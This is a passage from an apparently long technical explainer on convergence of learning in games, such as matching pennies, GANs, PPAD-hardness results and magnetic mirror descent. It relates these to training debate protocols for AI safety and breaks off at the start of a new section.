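Every step therefore takes the players further from the equilibrium. With η = 0.1, each step multiplies the squared distance by 1.01, so after 100 steps the distance is about 1.64 times its starting value. If both players start at 60% heads, one of them will be showing the same side every time after about 260 steps.

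Smaller steps slow the players' movement away from the equilibrium but don't reverse it. With η = 0.01, 1,000 steps equal 100 steps of 0.1 in total step size, and the distance from the equilibrium still grows by about 5%. With infinitely small steps, the players would follow a circle around the equilibrium. If they take turns instead of moving together, they follow a closed loop around it and never reach it.

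*Extragradient* steps turn the spiral inwards. Suppose x = 1 and y = 0. An ordinary step with η = 0.1 leaves x at 1, because y is zero, and moves y to 0.1, so the squared distance grows to 1.01. In an extragradient step, the players use (1, 0.1) only as a trial point. They calculate their gradients there, then apply them from (1, 0). Even still moves to 0.1, but Odd now reacts to Even's coming shift towards heads and moves to 0.99. The squared distance falls to 0.99² + 0.1² = 0.9901. Each further step multiplies the squared distance by 0.9901, so after 100 steps the distance is about 0.61 of its original value.

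This remedy is fragile because reinforcement learning estimates gradients from a sample of rounds, which makes them noisy. *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms* (Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher, 2020) notes that noise can stop extragradient methods from converging even in games as simple as this one, unless the designer adds further measures such as special step-size schedules. Regularised training, which penalises policies for becoming too predictable, also pulls the players inwards.

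### Average play and final play

A player whose strategy circles the equilibrium can still match it on average. Game theorists explain this with *regret*, which is how much more the player's best single fixed policy would have earned against the opponent's actual play than the player did earn. A learning rule is *no-regret* if its average regret per round falls towards zero whatever the opponent does. Gradient steps have this property in matching pennies if the players keep their probabilities between 0 and 1 and shrink their steps at a suitable rate.

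In a two-player zero-sum game, low regret makes the average policies an approximate equilibrium. Suppose Even has averaged a payoff of A, and each player's average regret is at most r. No fixed policy for Even would have averaged more than A + r against the policies Odd used, so none earns more than A + r against Odd's average policy. Likewise, Even's average policy earns at least A − r against any policy Odd plays. The exploitabilities of the two average policies therefore add up to at most 2r.

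The guarantee does not cover the policies the players have when training stops. Suppose Even shows heads 80% of the time during half of training and 20% during the other half. Its average policy is 50% heads, which nobody can exploit. But a developer who keeps only the final version gets a player with an exploitability of 0.6.

The developer can't fix this by averaging the weights, because a network's behaviour is not a linear function of its weights. For example, a network that multiplies its input by a and then by b returns the input unchanged both when a = b = 1 and when a = b = −1. Averaging these two sets of weights gives a = b = 0, and the resulting network returns zero for every input. Averaging weights from neighbouring steps of one run can work better, because behaviour changes almost linearly when the weights change only slightly, but a cycle moves the weights too far for this approximation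 to hold.

To play the average policy, a developer could store many old versions of the network and pick one at random for each game, or train a new network to imitate the mixture, as Brown and colleagues do in their poker method. Storing many versions of a large network takes a lot of space, and the imitating network adds its own errors. Even the regret guarantee doesn't apply when gradient descent adjusts the weights of a large network, because the payoff is then neither linear nor concave in each player's weights.

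No-regret learning has a weaker guarantee outside two-player zero-sum games. Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues cite the standard result that the frequencies with which players choose each combination of moves converge to the set of *coarse correlated equilibria*. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over combinations of moves where no player can gain on average by committing in advance to a single move while the others follow the distribution.

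This is a weak requirement. Suppose two couriers each go to the north gate or the south gate, and each earns 1 if they meet. Each can take the direct road or a detour that lowers their payoff by 0.4. The detour is worse whatever the other courier does, so neither takes it at a Nash equilibrium. But suppose a coin toss sends both to the same gate every day, and both always take the detour. Each averages 0.6. A courier who committed to one gate by the direct road would meet the other only half the time and average 0.5. The arrangement is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium, even though each courier would earn 0.4 more every day by taking the direct road to the same gate. Under many no-regret rules, the couriers would soon abandon the detour, but low regret alone doesn't guarantee this.

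Debate is zero-sum in the forms described so far, so this weakness would matter only if a designer changed the rewards, for instance by giving the debaters a shared bonus when the judge finds the exchange clear. Failing to reach a Nash equilibrium also does not always lower the players' payoffs. Czechowski and Piliouras (2023) give conditions under which a common family of no-regret rules gives the players a total payoff, averaged over time, at least as high as in a Nash equilibrium. Their result covers games in which each player's payoff is the sum of their payoffs from separate two-player games.

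### Coming to rest away from an equilibrium

Gradient descent can also settle at a point where one player is making the worst possible choice in its neighbourhood. Suppose that x minimises and y maximises

f(x, y) = −x²/2 + 2xy − 3y²/2.

With very small gradient steps, x changes at the rate x − 2y and y at the rate 2x − 3y, and every path leads to x = y = 0. Starting from x = 1 and y = 0, 100 steps of size 0.1 bring both within 0.001 of zero.

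But if y stays at 0, x's loss is −x²/2, which falls as x moves away from 0 in either direction, so the players have come to rest at a point that isn't even a local equilibrium. They stay there because y responds to x. If x moves to 0.1, its loss falls to −0.005 while y is still at 0. The best response for y is then 2x/3, or about 0.067, which raises x's loss to x²/6, or about 0.0017, compared with 0 before x moved.

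Zero is therefore a Stackelberg equilibrium with x as the leader. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, define a local version of this idea, which they call a *local minimax point*. At such a point, y can't gain by a small change, and x can't gain by a small change once y has made its best small adjustment in reply. Their test uses second derivatives. A point where both gradients are zero qualifies if

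f_yy < 0 and f_xx − f_xy²/f_yy > 0.

Here f_xx = −1, f_xy = 2 and f_yy = −3, so the second expression is −1 + 4/3 = 1/3, and the point zero passes the test. It is not a local Nash equilibrium, because that would require f_xx to be at least 0.

The difference can be large. If both numbers have to lie between −1 and 1, x can choose −1 or 1 by tossing a coin. The best response for y is then 0, and x's average loss is −0.5. At zero, x's loss is 0, so a network that settles there has an exploitability of 0.5.

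A developer watching these players would see the rewards level off and the weights stop changing. Buhl and colleagues accept diminishing returns as evidence of a local equilibrium, but these players have not reached one. A better test is to freeze y, nudge x slightly and continue training x alone. x's loss would start to fall immediately.

Whether the players settle at zero also depends on how fast each one learns. If x's learning rate is more than three times y's, x moves away from zero faster than y can correct it, so zero is no longer stable. Jin and colleagues prove that every strict local Nash equilibrium is stable under gradient steps, but that for any fixed ratio of learning rates, some games have stable points that are not local Stackelberg points with either player leading. They also prove that as the follower's learning rate grows without limit relative to the leader's, the stable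 points become exactly the local Stackelberg points, except in degenerate cases where the follower's payoff is flat in some direction.

This gives some support to Brown-Cohen and colleagues' advice to update the estimator several times for each prover update, because their guarantee concerns a Stackelberg equilibrium in which the prover leads. But the theorem only describes points where training could stop, and these points are only locally optimal. It doesn't show that training will stop.

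Jin and colleagues give an example of how much the restriction to small changes matters:

f(x, y) = 0.2xy − cos y.

Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and y between −2π and 2π. In the true Stackelberg equilibria, x is 0 and y is π or −π, and y's payoff is 1. If the players start at the equilibrium the designer wants, x = 0 and y = π, x can lower its loss by becoming negative. An optimal y would punish this by jumping to near −π, but gradient steps move it only a little. The players drift to x = −1 and y ≈ 2.94, where y's payoff is about 0.39. This is a local equilibrium because neither player can gain by a small change, but it is far from a global one, since jumping to y ≈ −3.34 would raise y's payoff to about 1.65.

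Jin and colleagues also analyse a leader whose opponent always finds a nearly best response, however far away it is. Gradient descent by the leader then converges to a point where small changes barely affect its loss after the response. The remaining error depends on how far the responses fall short of the best. Training against such an opponent would avoid both cycling and the drift in the last example, but finding near-best responses is itself a hard training problem.

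These false resting points don't exist when f is convex in x and concave in y. *Optimality and Stability in Non-Convex Smooth Games* (2020) proves that in such games, any point inside the permitted range where both gradients are zero is a full equilibrium. Matching pennies is such a game, but games between networks generally aren't.

### What trained image generators did

Until 2019, researchers had studied these effects mainly in small examples. In *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks*, Berard, Gidel and colleagues (2019) looked for them in trained GANs. They used two common training objectives on three datasets: an artificial mixture of two bell curves, handwritten digits, and small colour photographs. In each case, they took the best-performing version of the networks from training and measured how each player's loss curved around its weights.

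The generator was always at a saddle of its own loss, a point from which the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. Because a saddle is not a minimum, the networks were not at a local equilibrium. In most cases, the point was still stable when both networks trained together, and the generators performed well.

Berard and colleagues compare this to a ball on a saddle. The ball rolls off the side of a still saddle, but if the saddle turns fast enough, the side that was sloping down rises before the ball can get away, and the ball stays near the centre. In a GAN, the discriminator turns the saddle, because its weights determine which changes help the generator.

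They also found clear signs of rotation around the points where training ended, which does not happen around a minimum when a single network is trained against a fixed loss. But the networks were also attracted to those points, so they mostly spiralled inwards, unlike the players in matching pennies. On the artificial data, ordinary gradient descent gave unstable results, so they used extragradient steps instead.

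Their evidence against equilibrium is stronger than their evidence for stability, because they calculated only the largest curvatures. One clearly negative curvature is enough to show that a player could lower its loss, but a full test of stability needs every curvature. Some of the points were unstable and performed about as well as the others.

Later experiments with frozen discriminators, published by Farnia and Ozdaglar in 2020, support the main finding. Jin and colleagues' theory offers a partial explanation, since the leader in a Stackelberg equilibrium may sit at a saddle of its own loss. It doesn't explain the result for one of the objectives on the colour photographs, where the discriminator was at a saddle too. The discriminator is the follower, and a saddle can't be the best response that a follower has to play at a Stackelberg equilibrium.

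This evidence is fairly old and comes from small networks. Most work on image generation has since moved to diffusion models, which train one network on a fixed objective. The comparison with debate is also limited, because people can see whether a generated face looks real and so can use a GAN without knowing whether it reached an equilibrium. They can't check the answers debate is meant to provide in the same way.

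### What no learning rule can guarantee

Several theorems show that no learning rule can avoid all of these failures in every game, but they rest on different assumptions, and some don't apply to two-player zero-sum games.

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) prove in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* that no uncoupled rule is guaranteed to reach a Nash equilibrium in every game, even among games that have only one equilibrium. A rule is *uncoupled* if a player's adjustments don't depend on the other players' payoffs, though they may depend on its own payoffs and on what everyone is currently doing. Ordinary gradient descent is uncoupled, but LOLA isn't, because it uses the opponent's payoffs to predict the opponent's next step.

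One of their proofs uses a game with three players who have two moves each. Player 1 wants to choose differently from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. At the only equilibrium, all three choose each move half the time. If player 3's payoffs change slightly, player 1's equilibrium probability changes, because player 1 has to keep player 3 indifferent between its moves. The other two players' probabilities stay at one half.

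Player 1's rule can't depend on player 3's payoffs. To work in all these games, the rule must therefore leave player 1 where it is at any probability near one half when the other two players are at one half. So in the original game, nothing pushes player 1 back if it alone drifts from equilibrium, and the same is true of players 2 and 3. This means that the diagonal entries are all zero in the matrix that describes small movements around the equilibrium. The growth rates of small disturbances add up to the sum of those entries, which is zero, so the rates can't all be negative and the equilibrium can't attract the players from every direction.

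The theorem covers smooth rules in continuous time that use no randomness and no memory beyond the current policies. In *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell show that uncoupled rules can succeed if players experiment at random and remember some of the past. When a game has an equilibrium in which no player randomises, remembering the last two rounds is enough to reach one. But these rules search by trying out whole policies at random, which would be hopeless for networks with billions of weights. Hart and Mas-Colell also note that uncoupled rules can converge in two-player zero-sum games, where a player can work out its opponent's payoffs from its own. Their theorem is therefore not an objection to debate.

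*An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) drops the condition that rules be uncoupled. It gives a two-player game with three moves each in which no continuous learning process converges to exactly the set of Nash equilibria. The equilibria of this game form a closed loop. The space of all possible policies has no hole, so a process that carried the whole space smoothly onto the loop would have to create a hole, which is topologically impossible.

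*On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026) calls this counterexample somewhat unsatisfying. A process that moves directly to one chosen equilibrium converges in every game. The theorem rules it out only because the process settles on one point of the loop instead of the whole loop. The game is also degenerate, so a small change to its payoffs could remove the loop. The paper argues that the real obstacle to natural learning rules is computational hardness.

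Milionis and colleagues also prove a theorem that does not depend on such rare games. Randomly chosen payoffs have a positive chance of producing a game in which no process converges to the set of approximate equilibria once ε is small enough. But the topological obstacle doesn't arise in finite two-player zero-sum games, where any mixture of two optimal policies is also optimal, so the equilibria can't form a loop.

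Two results from 2020 are more directly relevant to training networks, because they concern players that adjust numerical weights and include zero-sum games. Letcher (2020), in *On the Impossibility of Global Convergence in Multi-Loss Optimization*, calls a learning algorithm reasonable if it stops only where every player's gradient is zero and avoids points from which all the players could improve by moving in any direction. Letcher constructs a two-player game in which a reasonable algorithm must avoid the only point with zero gradients. In this game, any reasonable algorithm either cycles or drives both players' losses to infinity.

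That game is not zero-sum, but Letcher gives another that is. The first player minimises, and the second maximises,

xy − x²/2 + y²/2 + x⁴/4 − y⁴/4.

Near zero, both players gain by moving outwards, but far from zero, the fourth powers push them back. With very small gradient steps, the players move outwards when their distance from zero is below 1 and inwards when it is above √2, so they end up circling zero between those two distances. Letcher proves that many algorithms, including extragradient, LOLA and stable opponent shaping, fail to converge in this game when the learning rate is small.

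As Letcher says, the problem is more with the game than with the algorithms. The game has no equilibrium in which each player picks a single number. It has one in which each player chooses 1 or −1 by tossing a coin, but an algorithm that keeps only one number per player can't represent that. Networks of limited capacity can have the same problem, and a network that could randomise in the right way would avoid it.

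Another of Letcher's theorems covers games that do have a suitable resting point. For any reasonable algorithm and any distribution of starting weights, there is a game in which the gradients vanish only at a stable local equilibrium, and the algorithm will almost certainly fail to reach it. The region from which training would reach the equilibrium can be arbitrarily small.

Developers can't count on finding a number to monitor that improves steadily in every game. When a single network trains alone, its loss can fall at every step until training stops. Letcher shows that in the first two games described here, no continuous function of the weights does this if a reasonable algorithm keeps the weights bounded.

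Hsieh and colleagues study noisy gradients and steps that shrink over time. They prove that a wide range of methods, including ordinary gradient steps and extragradient, end up in sets that the same continuous process would produce. These sets may be single points, cycles, or more complicated sets whose states recur if we allow arbitrarily small errors. *From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets* proposes sets of this kind as the place where learning goes when it doesn't reach an equilibrium.

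The result explains why success in matching pennies may not carry over to other games. Hsieh and colleagues change the payoff from xy to

xy + ε(y²/2 − y⁴/4),

where ε is a small positive number. The players now end up on a cycle at a distance of about √(4/3), or 1.15, from zero, even with extragradient steps. The inward pull of an extragradient step is proportional to η², while the new term pushes outwards in proportion to η, so the outward push wins once the steps are small. Another of their examples has a perfectly good stable solution, but a cycle around it repels players that approach from outside.

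Common practical adjustments don't solve these examples. The theorems cover players that take turns and schedules where one player updates five times for each update of the other, so giving the estimator in a debate a fixed number of extra updates would not rule out such cycles. In simulations, the popular optimiser Adam failed on both games. Averaging the weights over time made them settle, but at points where the gradients were not zero. The theorems don't cover methods that can call on a best response or that sample from mixed strategies, which the earlier examples also support.

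These examples have two variables, while networks have billions. Hsieh and colleagues describe their results as a cautionary tale and don't claim that cycles are the main reason GANs fail. Letcher leaves open whether cycles arise in GANs or in reinforcement learning with several agents, and suggests that local minima with large regions of attraction might prevent them. The GANs that Berard and colleagues examined rotated but mostly settled, which is consistent with that suggestion, although the points where they settled were not equilibria.

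## Hardness results, and games that networks provably solve

The failures described so far belong to particular learning rules, but complexity theory gives strong reasons to doubt that a cleverer algorithm would find an equilibrium in every game. Convergence proofs exist for games with special structure, but debate between language models violates at least one assumption of each proof discussed here.

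### Hard problems that always have a solution

Each point in a huge set is named by a string of N zeros and ones. One short program takes any point and gives the next point on its line, and another gives the previous point. The point 00…0 has a next point but no previous one. Its line can't loop back to an earlier point, because that point would then have two previous points, so the line must end. The task is to find a point, other than 00…0, where some line starts or ends.

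Following the line from 00…0 always works, but it can take up to 2ᴺ steps, or about 10³⁰ when N is 100. Nobody knows a method that is fast for every pair of programs. Computer scientists call this problem End-of-the-Line, and *PPAD* is the class of problems that translate efficiently into it. A problem is *PPAD-hard* if a fast algorithm for it would solve every problem in PPAD quickly, and *PPAD-complete* if it is also in PPAD. Most researchers expect that no fast algorithm exists for PPAD-hard problems, but nobody has proved it.

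Finding a Nash equilibrium is a search problem that always has a solution, because Nash's theorem guarantees that every finite game has an equilibrium. In 2006, Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou showed that the problem is PPAD-complete in general games, and Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng showed that this is true even with only two players.

Two-player zero-sum games are much easier. Let aᵢⱼ be the first player's payoff when it makes move i and its opponent makes move j. The first player needs probabilities pᵢ that make v as large as possible while satisfying

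Σᵢ pᵢaᵢⱼ ≥ v for every move j.

In matching pennies, these conditions are 2p − 1 ≥ v and 1 − 2p ≥ v, so the best choice is p = 1/2, with v = 0. Maximizing v under such conditions is a *linear program*, which computers can solve in time polynomial in the size of the payoff table. The method works because a zero-sum opponent gains exactly what the first player loses. In other games, an opponent has no particular reason to hold the first player down to v.

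Debate is zero-sum, but its payoff table is too large to solve with a linear program. If each debater makes a single statement of 100 tokens (words or parts of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000, each has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible statements. A network avoids listing them all by computing their probabilities from far fewer weights, perhaps a trillion.

This saving has a drawback, because the payoff is linear in the probabilities but usually neither linear nor concave in the weights. In the centred version of matching pennies, with payoff xy, suppose that Even's network sets y = ab, where a and b are its weights. If Odd always shows heads (x = 1), Even's payoff is ab. Training can then stop at a = b = 0, where Even's gradient is zero, although Even could win every round.

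### Hardness when the payoff is not convex-concave

*The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) studies games in which one player chooses x to minimise a smooth function f(x, y) and the other chooses y to maximise it. As in matching pennies, such a game may have no equilibrium unless the players randomise. The paper proves that deciding whether a game has even an approximate equilibrium in which neither player randomises is NP-hard, so a fast algorithm for this problem would yield one for every problem in NP.

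An approximate local equilibrium is a point from which neither player can gain more than ε by moving a distance of at most δ. Let L be a limit on how quickly the gradient of the objective f can change. If δ is below √(2ε/L), such a point always exists, but finding one is PPAD-complete.

This goal is weaker than the local equilibrium that Buhl and colleagues need. Over such short distances, curvature alone can't improve a player's result by as much as ε, so a point meets the definition if both gradients are close to zero or push against the edge of the permitted range, with little else required. The false resting points described earlier, where one player's choice is the worst in its neighbourhood, therefore also qualify. Even with this weaker definition, finding a point that meets it is hard in the worst case.

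Daskalakis and colleagues also prove a limit that doesn't depend on unproved beliefs about PPAD. In some games, any algorithm that learns about f only by evaluating it and its gradient at chosen points needs a number of evaluations that grows exponentially with the number of variables. By contrast, gradient descent needs only about L/ε evaluations, ignoring a constant, to reach an approximate local minimum of a function with values between −1 and 1. With L = 10 and ε = 0.001, that is around 10,000 evaluations, however many variables there are.

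Minimisation is easier because each step lowers f, which can't fall below −1, so progress eventually stops. In a game, y's next step can undo x's progress.

The 2020 hardness proof relied on limits that tie the players' choices together, such as a rule that x and y must stay close. It therefore doesn't cover networks trained against each other, since each can change its weights whatever the other does. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) showed that these limits alone can make the problem hard. If the two players face different limits of this kind, the problem is PPAD-hard even when the payoff is linear in each player's choice, as in matching pennies.

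Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, closed the gap by proving that the problem remains PPAD-hard when each variable can take any value between 0 and 1, regardless of the others. Earlier proofs for general games made one player imitate the other, which is difficult in a zero-sum game because the other player then has an incentive to move away. The new proof instead represents each value in a logical circuit by the distance between the players' numbers, large for 1 and small for 0. At any resting point, either the circuit works correctly, which solves one PPAD-hard problem, or it fails somewhere, and the numbers at the point of failure give a solution to another.

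### What worst-case hardness implies

These theorems concern the hardest games in a very broad class. Their proofs construct payoffs that encode difficult circuits, and there is no evidence that the payoffs in an ordinary debate about a drug trial do the same. Finding the best possible weights for a single network is also intractable in the worst case, yet engineers train huge networks successfully. This comparison is only partly reassuring, because a single network trained on a smooth loss will reach a point where its gradient is close to zero, and networks in a game have no such guarantee.

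If PPAD-hard problems have no fast algorithms, then no efficient method, including gradient descent, reaches a local equilibrium in every smooth zero-sum game. A developer who claims that training has converged therefore needs an argument that uses some property of the particular game, or evidence from the trained networks.

Buhl and colleagues offer weak evidence that training is tractable. They say, without citing a source, that algorithms can solve tabular Stackelberg games in "polynomial (indeed linear) time". Linear time is correct if the leader must commit to a single move. A program reads through the payoff table once, finds the follower's best reply to each of the leader's moves, and keeps the move that leaves the leader best off. If the players take turns and see every move, the program can work backwards from the final positions in time proportional to the number of positions.

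If the leader can randomise, a two-player game can still be solved in polynomial time, though it generally takes more than one pass through the table. For each of the follower's moves, a linear program finds the leader's best probabilities among those that make that move a best response, and the leader then picks the best of these results. In a zero-sum game, one linear program is enough, because a player that can randomise loses nothing by committing first. Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2006 that the problem becomes NP-hard with two followers, or with one follower whose payoffs the leader doesn't know for certain.

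So the remark holds for many two-player games, but the time required depends on the size of the table. If each debater makes one 100-token statement, the table has about 10⁹⁴⁰ entries, too many to go through even once.

### Games that are simple in the networks' outputs

A game may look complicated only because the weights determine behaviour in a complicated way. Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras (2021), in *Solving Min-Max Optimization with Hidden Structure via Gradient Descent Ascent*, study payoffs of the form

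L(F(θ), G(φ)),

where θ and φ are the players' weights, F and G turn the weights into outputs, and L is convex in the first player's outputs and concave in the second's. They call this a *hidden convex-concave game*. Matching pennies is an example if each player sets its probability of heads to 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), using a single weight θ.

They prove that infinitely small gradient steps lead to an equilibrium of the hidden game, not merely to a local one. But the proof needs L to be *strictly* convex or concave for at least one player, meaning that its graph has no straight stretches. Matching pennies fails this condition because its payoff is linear in each player's probability, and the players circle the equilibrium. Flokas and colleagues show that a small penalty on large outputs solves this problem. With a penalty of strength λ, the players' distance from the penalized game's equilibrium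 shrinks at least as fast as a multiple of e^(−cλt), where t is training time and c depends on the starting weights. If the original game has a single, well-behaved equilibrium, a small enough λ moves it as little as the designer wants.

Whether training reaches equilibrium also depends on the starting weights. Suppose Even has only one weight. As the weight rises from 0 to 1, Even's probability of heads falls from 90% to 60%. As the weight rises further, the probability climbs to 80% and then falls to 10%. If the weight starts at 0.5, gradient steps can lower the probability to 60% but can't move the weight past the rise that follows. Even then never reaches the equilibrium probability of 50%, and an opponent can win an average of 0.2 a round from it indefinitely. The theorem therefore assumes a *safe* start, from which every output can reach its equilibrium value without passing such a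 turning point.

Even from a safe start, the outputs may move away from the equilibrium for a while. The proof tracks a different quantity, which never rises. For an output f with equilibrium value p, it is

∫ (z − p)/‖∇f‖² dz, taken from p to the output's current value,

where ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to its weights when the output equals z. Distances count for more where the output responds weakly to its weights, since training takes longer to cross them. The full measure adds up these terms for all the outputs of both players.

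The original GAN game fits this theory if the data can take only finitely many values and the networks have separate weights for each value. The payoff is then linear in the generator's probabilities and strictly concave in the discriminator's estimates. In a simulation by Flokas and colleagues with four possible values, the players converged to the equilibrium.

Debate also has some hidden structure, because a debater's expected payoff is linear in the probabilities of its complete sequences of statements, given what its opponent says, however erratic the judge is. But a language model produces probabilities for one token at a time. Suppose a debater wins only if it makes two particular statements in a row, with probabilities p₁ and p₂. Its expected payoff is p₁p₂, which isn't concave. The payoff is 0 if it never makes either statement, 1 if it always makes both, and 0.25 if it makes each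 with probability 0.5.

A language model also breaks the theorem's assumption that each output has its own weights, because the same weights set the probabilities of every token in every debate.

### What very wide networks gain

*Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2025) studies games between two neural networks and mentions debate among its motivating applications. Each network has a single hidden layer, and its outputs can share weights. The networks take turns making gradient steps because simultaneous steps can diverge in such games.

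Their argument depends on how freely a network can change its outputs. Let g be the gradient of the payoff with respect to the outputs, and let J be the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the weights is Jᵀg. Its length is at least σ times the length of g, where σ measures how strongly the weights can move the outputs in the least responsive direction. If σ is above zero, the weight gradient can be zero only where g is zero. In the example with y = ab, J is (b, a), which is zero at a = b = 0, so Even stops there although raising y would increase its payoff.

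If the hidden game also has a minimum amount of curvature for each player, both gradients can vanish only at an equilibrium. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis prove that σ is very likely to be positive at the start if the networks are wide enough and their initial weights are drawn from a suitable bell curve. They then show that the weights don't move far enough during training for σ to reach zero, partly because wide networks with such weights start fairly close to an equilibrium.

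Under these conditions, the networks approach an equilibrium exponentially fast. The number of steps grows only with log(1/ε), so halving the permitted error adds a fixed number of steps. The required width is large, however. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it is

μ²n³/d,

where n is the number of training examples, d is the number of input values in each and μ measures the curvature of the hidden game. With μ = 1 and d = 100, a thousand examples require around 10 million hidden units, and ten thousand examples require around 10 billion. For a single network trained on a fixed loss, comparable proofs need a width proportional only to n.

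Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis consider the architecture the main gap between their theorem and practice, since practical networks have many layers of limited width. The condition on σ is also a problem for language models, because it can't hold if there are more outputs to control than weights. A model with a trillion weights and a vocabulary of 50,000 reaches that limit at about 20 million token positions, or 10,000 debates of 2,000 tokens each. As the example with two statements shows, a debate's payoff need not be convex-concave in token probabilities, however wide the network is.

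*Mean-field* analysis treats the hidden layer as infinitely wide. The network's output is then an average over its hidden units, so it is linear in the distribution of the units. If the payoff is convex-concave in the outputs, it is also convex-concave in these distributions. This doesn't prove convergence, because gradient descent moves each unit a little at a time and can't shift probability freely from one kind of unit to another. Adding random noise to the updates can keep units from getting stuck, but it also spreads out the equilibrium distributions. The first step of this argument fails for debate, for the reason given earlier, and real language models have finite width.

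### Two learning rates

*Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich, 2021) proves a result about training that looks more like reinforcement learning in practice. It studies zero-sum *Markov games*, in which both players see the current state and choose moves at the same time, and the game then goes to a new state that depends on those moves. The game has finitely many states and some chance of ending at every step. Each player sees its own moves and rewards but not its opponent's moves, and learns by a standard policy-gradient method.

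The payoff in such a game is not convex-concave in the policies. But if one player keeps its policy fixed, every local optimum for the other is also a global optimum, as long as training covers the important states. A player that learns much faster than its opponent can therefore stay close to a best response, and the slower player can improve against it without the two policies cycling.

For a target error ε, the theorem sets the slow player's learning rate in proportion to ε^10.5 and the fast player's in proportion to ε^6. With ε = 0.1, the fast player's rate is about 30,000 times the slow player's, ignoring constants. The number of games needed is polynomial in 1/ε and in the numbers of states and moves. Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich did not try to optimize the exponents and expect others can improve them.

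The guarantee covers only the slow player, and only on average over training. If a developer picks one of the slow player's past policies at random, the expected exploitability is at most ε, but the final policy may be worse. To get a good policy for the other player, the developer can train again with the learning rates swapped.

This fits prover-estimator debate fairly well, because Brown-Cohen and colleagues' guarantee also concerns a leader, here the prover, whose opponent responds almost perfectly. The prover would be the slow learner. In *Learning Theory*, another page of its research agenda, AISI asks whether theorists can derive a critical learning rate at which debate training is certain to reach an honest equilibrium. AISI lists this among questions on which it knows of no earlier work.

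But the theorem assumes that each player has a separate set of adjustable probabilities for every state, as in a table. A debater would need a separate set for every possible partial transcript. Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich left extending the result to simple forms of shared weights for future work.

The coverage assumption also fails for debate. The bound depends on the ratio of how often good play reaches a state to how often games start there. If good play reaches a state 20% of the time and 0.1% of games start in it, the ratio is 200. Debates normally start with a question and an empty transcript, so every later state has an infinite ratio and the bound is useless. A developer could start some training debates from partial transcripts, but could cover only a tiny fraction of the possible transcripts.

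Equal learning rates may also work in some of these games. In experiments on small, randomly generated Markov games, extragradient steps appeared to converge when both players learned at the same rate. The usual method of proving convergence doesn't work even for some games with a single state, and Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich left finding a proof as an open problem.

### Training with a pull towards a fixed policy

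Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning*, study *magnetic mirror descent*, which prevents cycling by pulling each player towards a fixed policy called the magnet. If π(a) is the current probability of move a, ρ(a) is its probability under the magnet and q(a) is its estimated payoff, the new probability is proportional to

[π(a) · ρ(a)^(αη) · e^(ηq(a))]^(1/(1 + αη)).

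Here η is the step size and α is the strength of the pull. Moves with high payoffs become more likely, but the magnet limits large changes. The players' strategies stop changing when π(a) is proportional to ρ(a)e^(q(a)/α). If the magnet gives every move the same probability, this is the quantal response equilibrium described earlier, with λ = 1/α.

Sokota and colleagues prove that in a two-player zero-sum game given by a payoff table, the players' final policies converge to this equilibrium without averaging over training. If η is at most α/L², where L is now the largest payoff in the table, each step divides a measure of the remaining distance by at least 1 + αη. A stronger pull speeds up convergence but makes the equilibrium less accurate.

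Suppose that in matching pennies, Even wins 3 instead of 1 when both coins show heads, and the other payoffs stay the same. At the Nash equilibrium, both players show heads a third of the time, and Even wins an average of 1/3 per game. The table shows the strategies the players converge to with a uniform magnet, and the theorem's upper bound on the number of steps needed to halve the distance measure.

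| | α = 0.5 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Even shows heads | 40% | 35% |
| Odd shows heads | 30% | 32% |
| Even's exploitability | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Odd's exploitability | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Steps to halve the distance | 25 | 620 |

With a fixed magnet, exploitability generally stays above zero however long training lasts. To reach a Nash equilibrium, a developer has to gradually weaken the magnet's pull or move the magnet. *NashDreamer* (2026) describes a related method, Regularized Nash Dynamics, which subtracts a penalty from the rewards when a player departs from a reference policy. The method periodically replaces the reference with the current policy, and the solutions of the successive games converge to a Nash equilibrium of the original game.

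In tests on small games, including simplified forms of poker with up to 9,300 decision points, Sokota and colleagues found that magnetic mirror descent was competitive with counterfactual regret minimisation, a leading specialised method for such games. Networks trained with it on small versions of two board games with hidden moves also became less exploitable by an approximate measure, although the convergence theorem does not cover these networks.

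Companies already use a similar pull when they train language models with reinforcement learning, by penalising departures from an earlier version of the model. In debate, this could preserve the earlier model's mistakes. Suppose that model gives a wrong answer 90% of the time and the right one 10%, and α is 0.1. If the wrong answer's payoff is 0.5 lower than the right one's, a debater whose training has converged still gives the wrong answer about 6% of the time. If the gap is only 0.02, the debater gives the wrong answer about 88% of the time, even though the right answer has the higher payoff.

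The convergence theorem requires a payoff that is convex-concave in the quantities that training adjusts. Games given by a payoff table meet this condition, as does poker if training adjusts the probabilities of whole sequences of moves. The payoff isn't convex-concave in a language model's weights. A developer could make it so by penalising changes to the weights heavily enough, but if the payoff curves sharply, the penalty needed could keep the debaters close to their starting weights.

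## Players that do not find, or do not try, the best strategy

Many convergence theorems assume that players receive information a debater never gets. *Learning in Games with Progressive Hiding* (2024) describes counterfactual regret minimisation as giving each learner the expected reward of every move it could have made. Theorems about sampled play usually assume instead that the players reach every important situation often enough to learn from it. A debater finds out only whether it won with the statements it made, and it may never make the best ones.

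### A winning argument that never comes up

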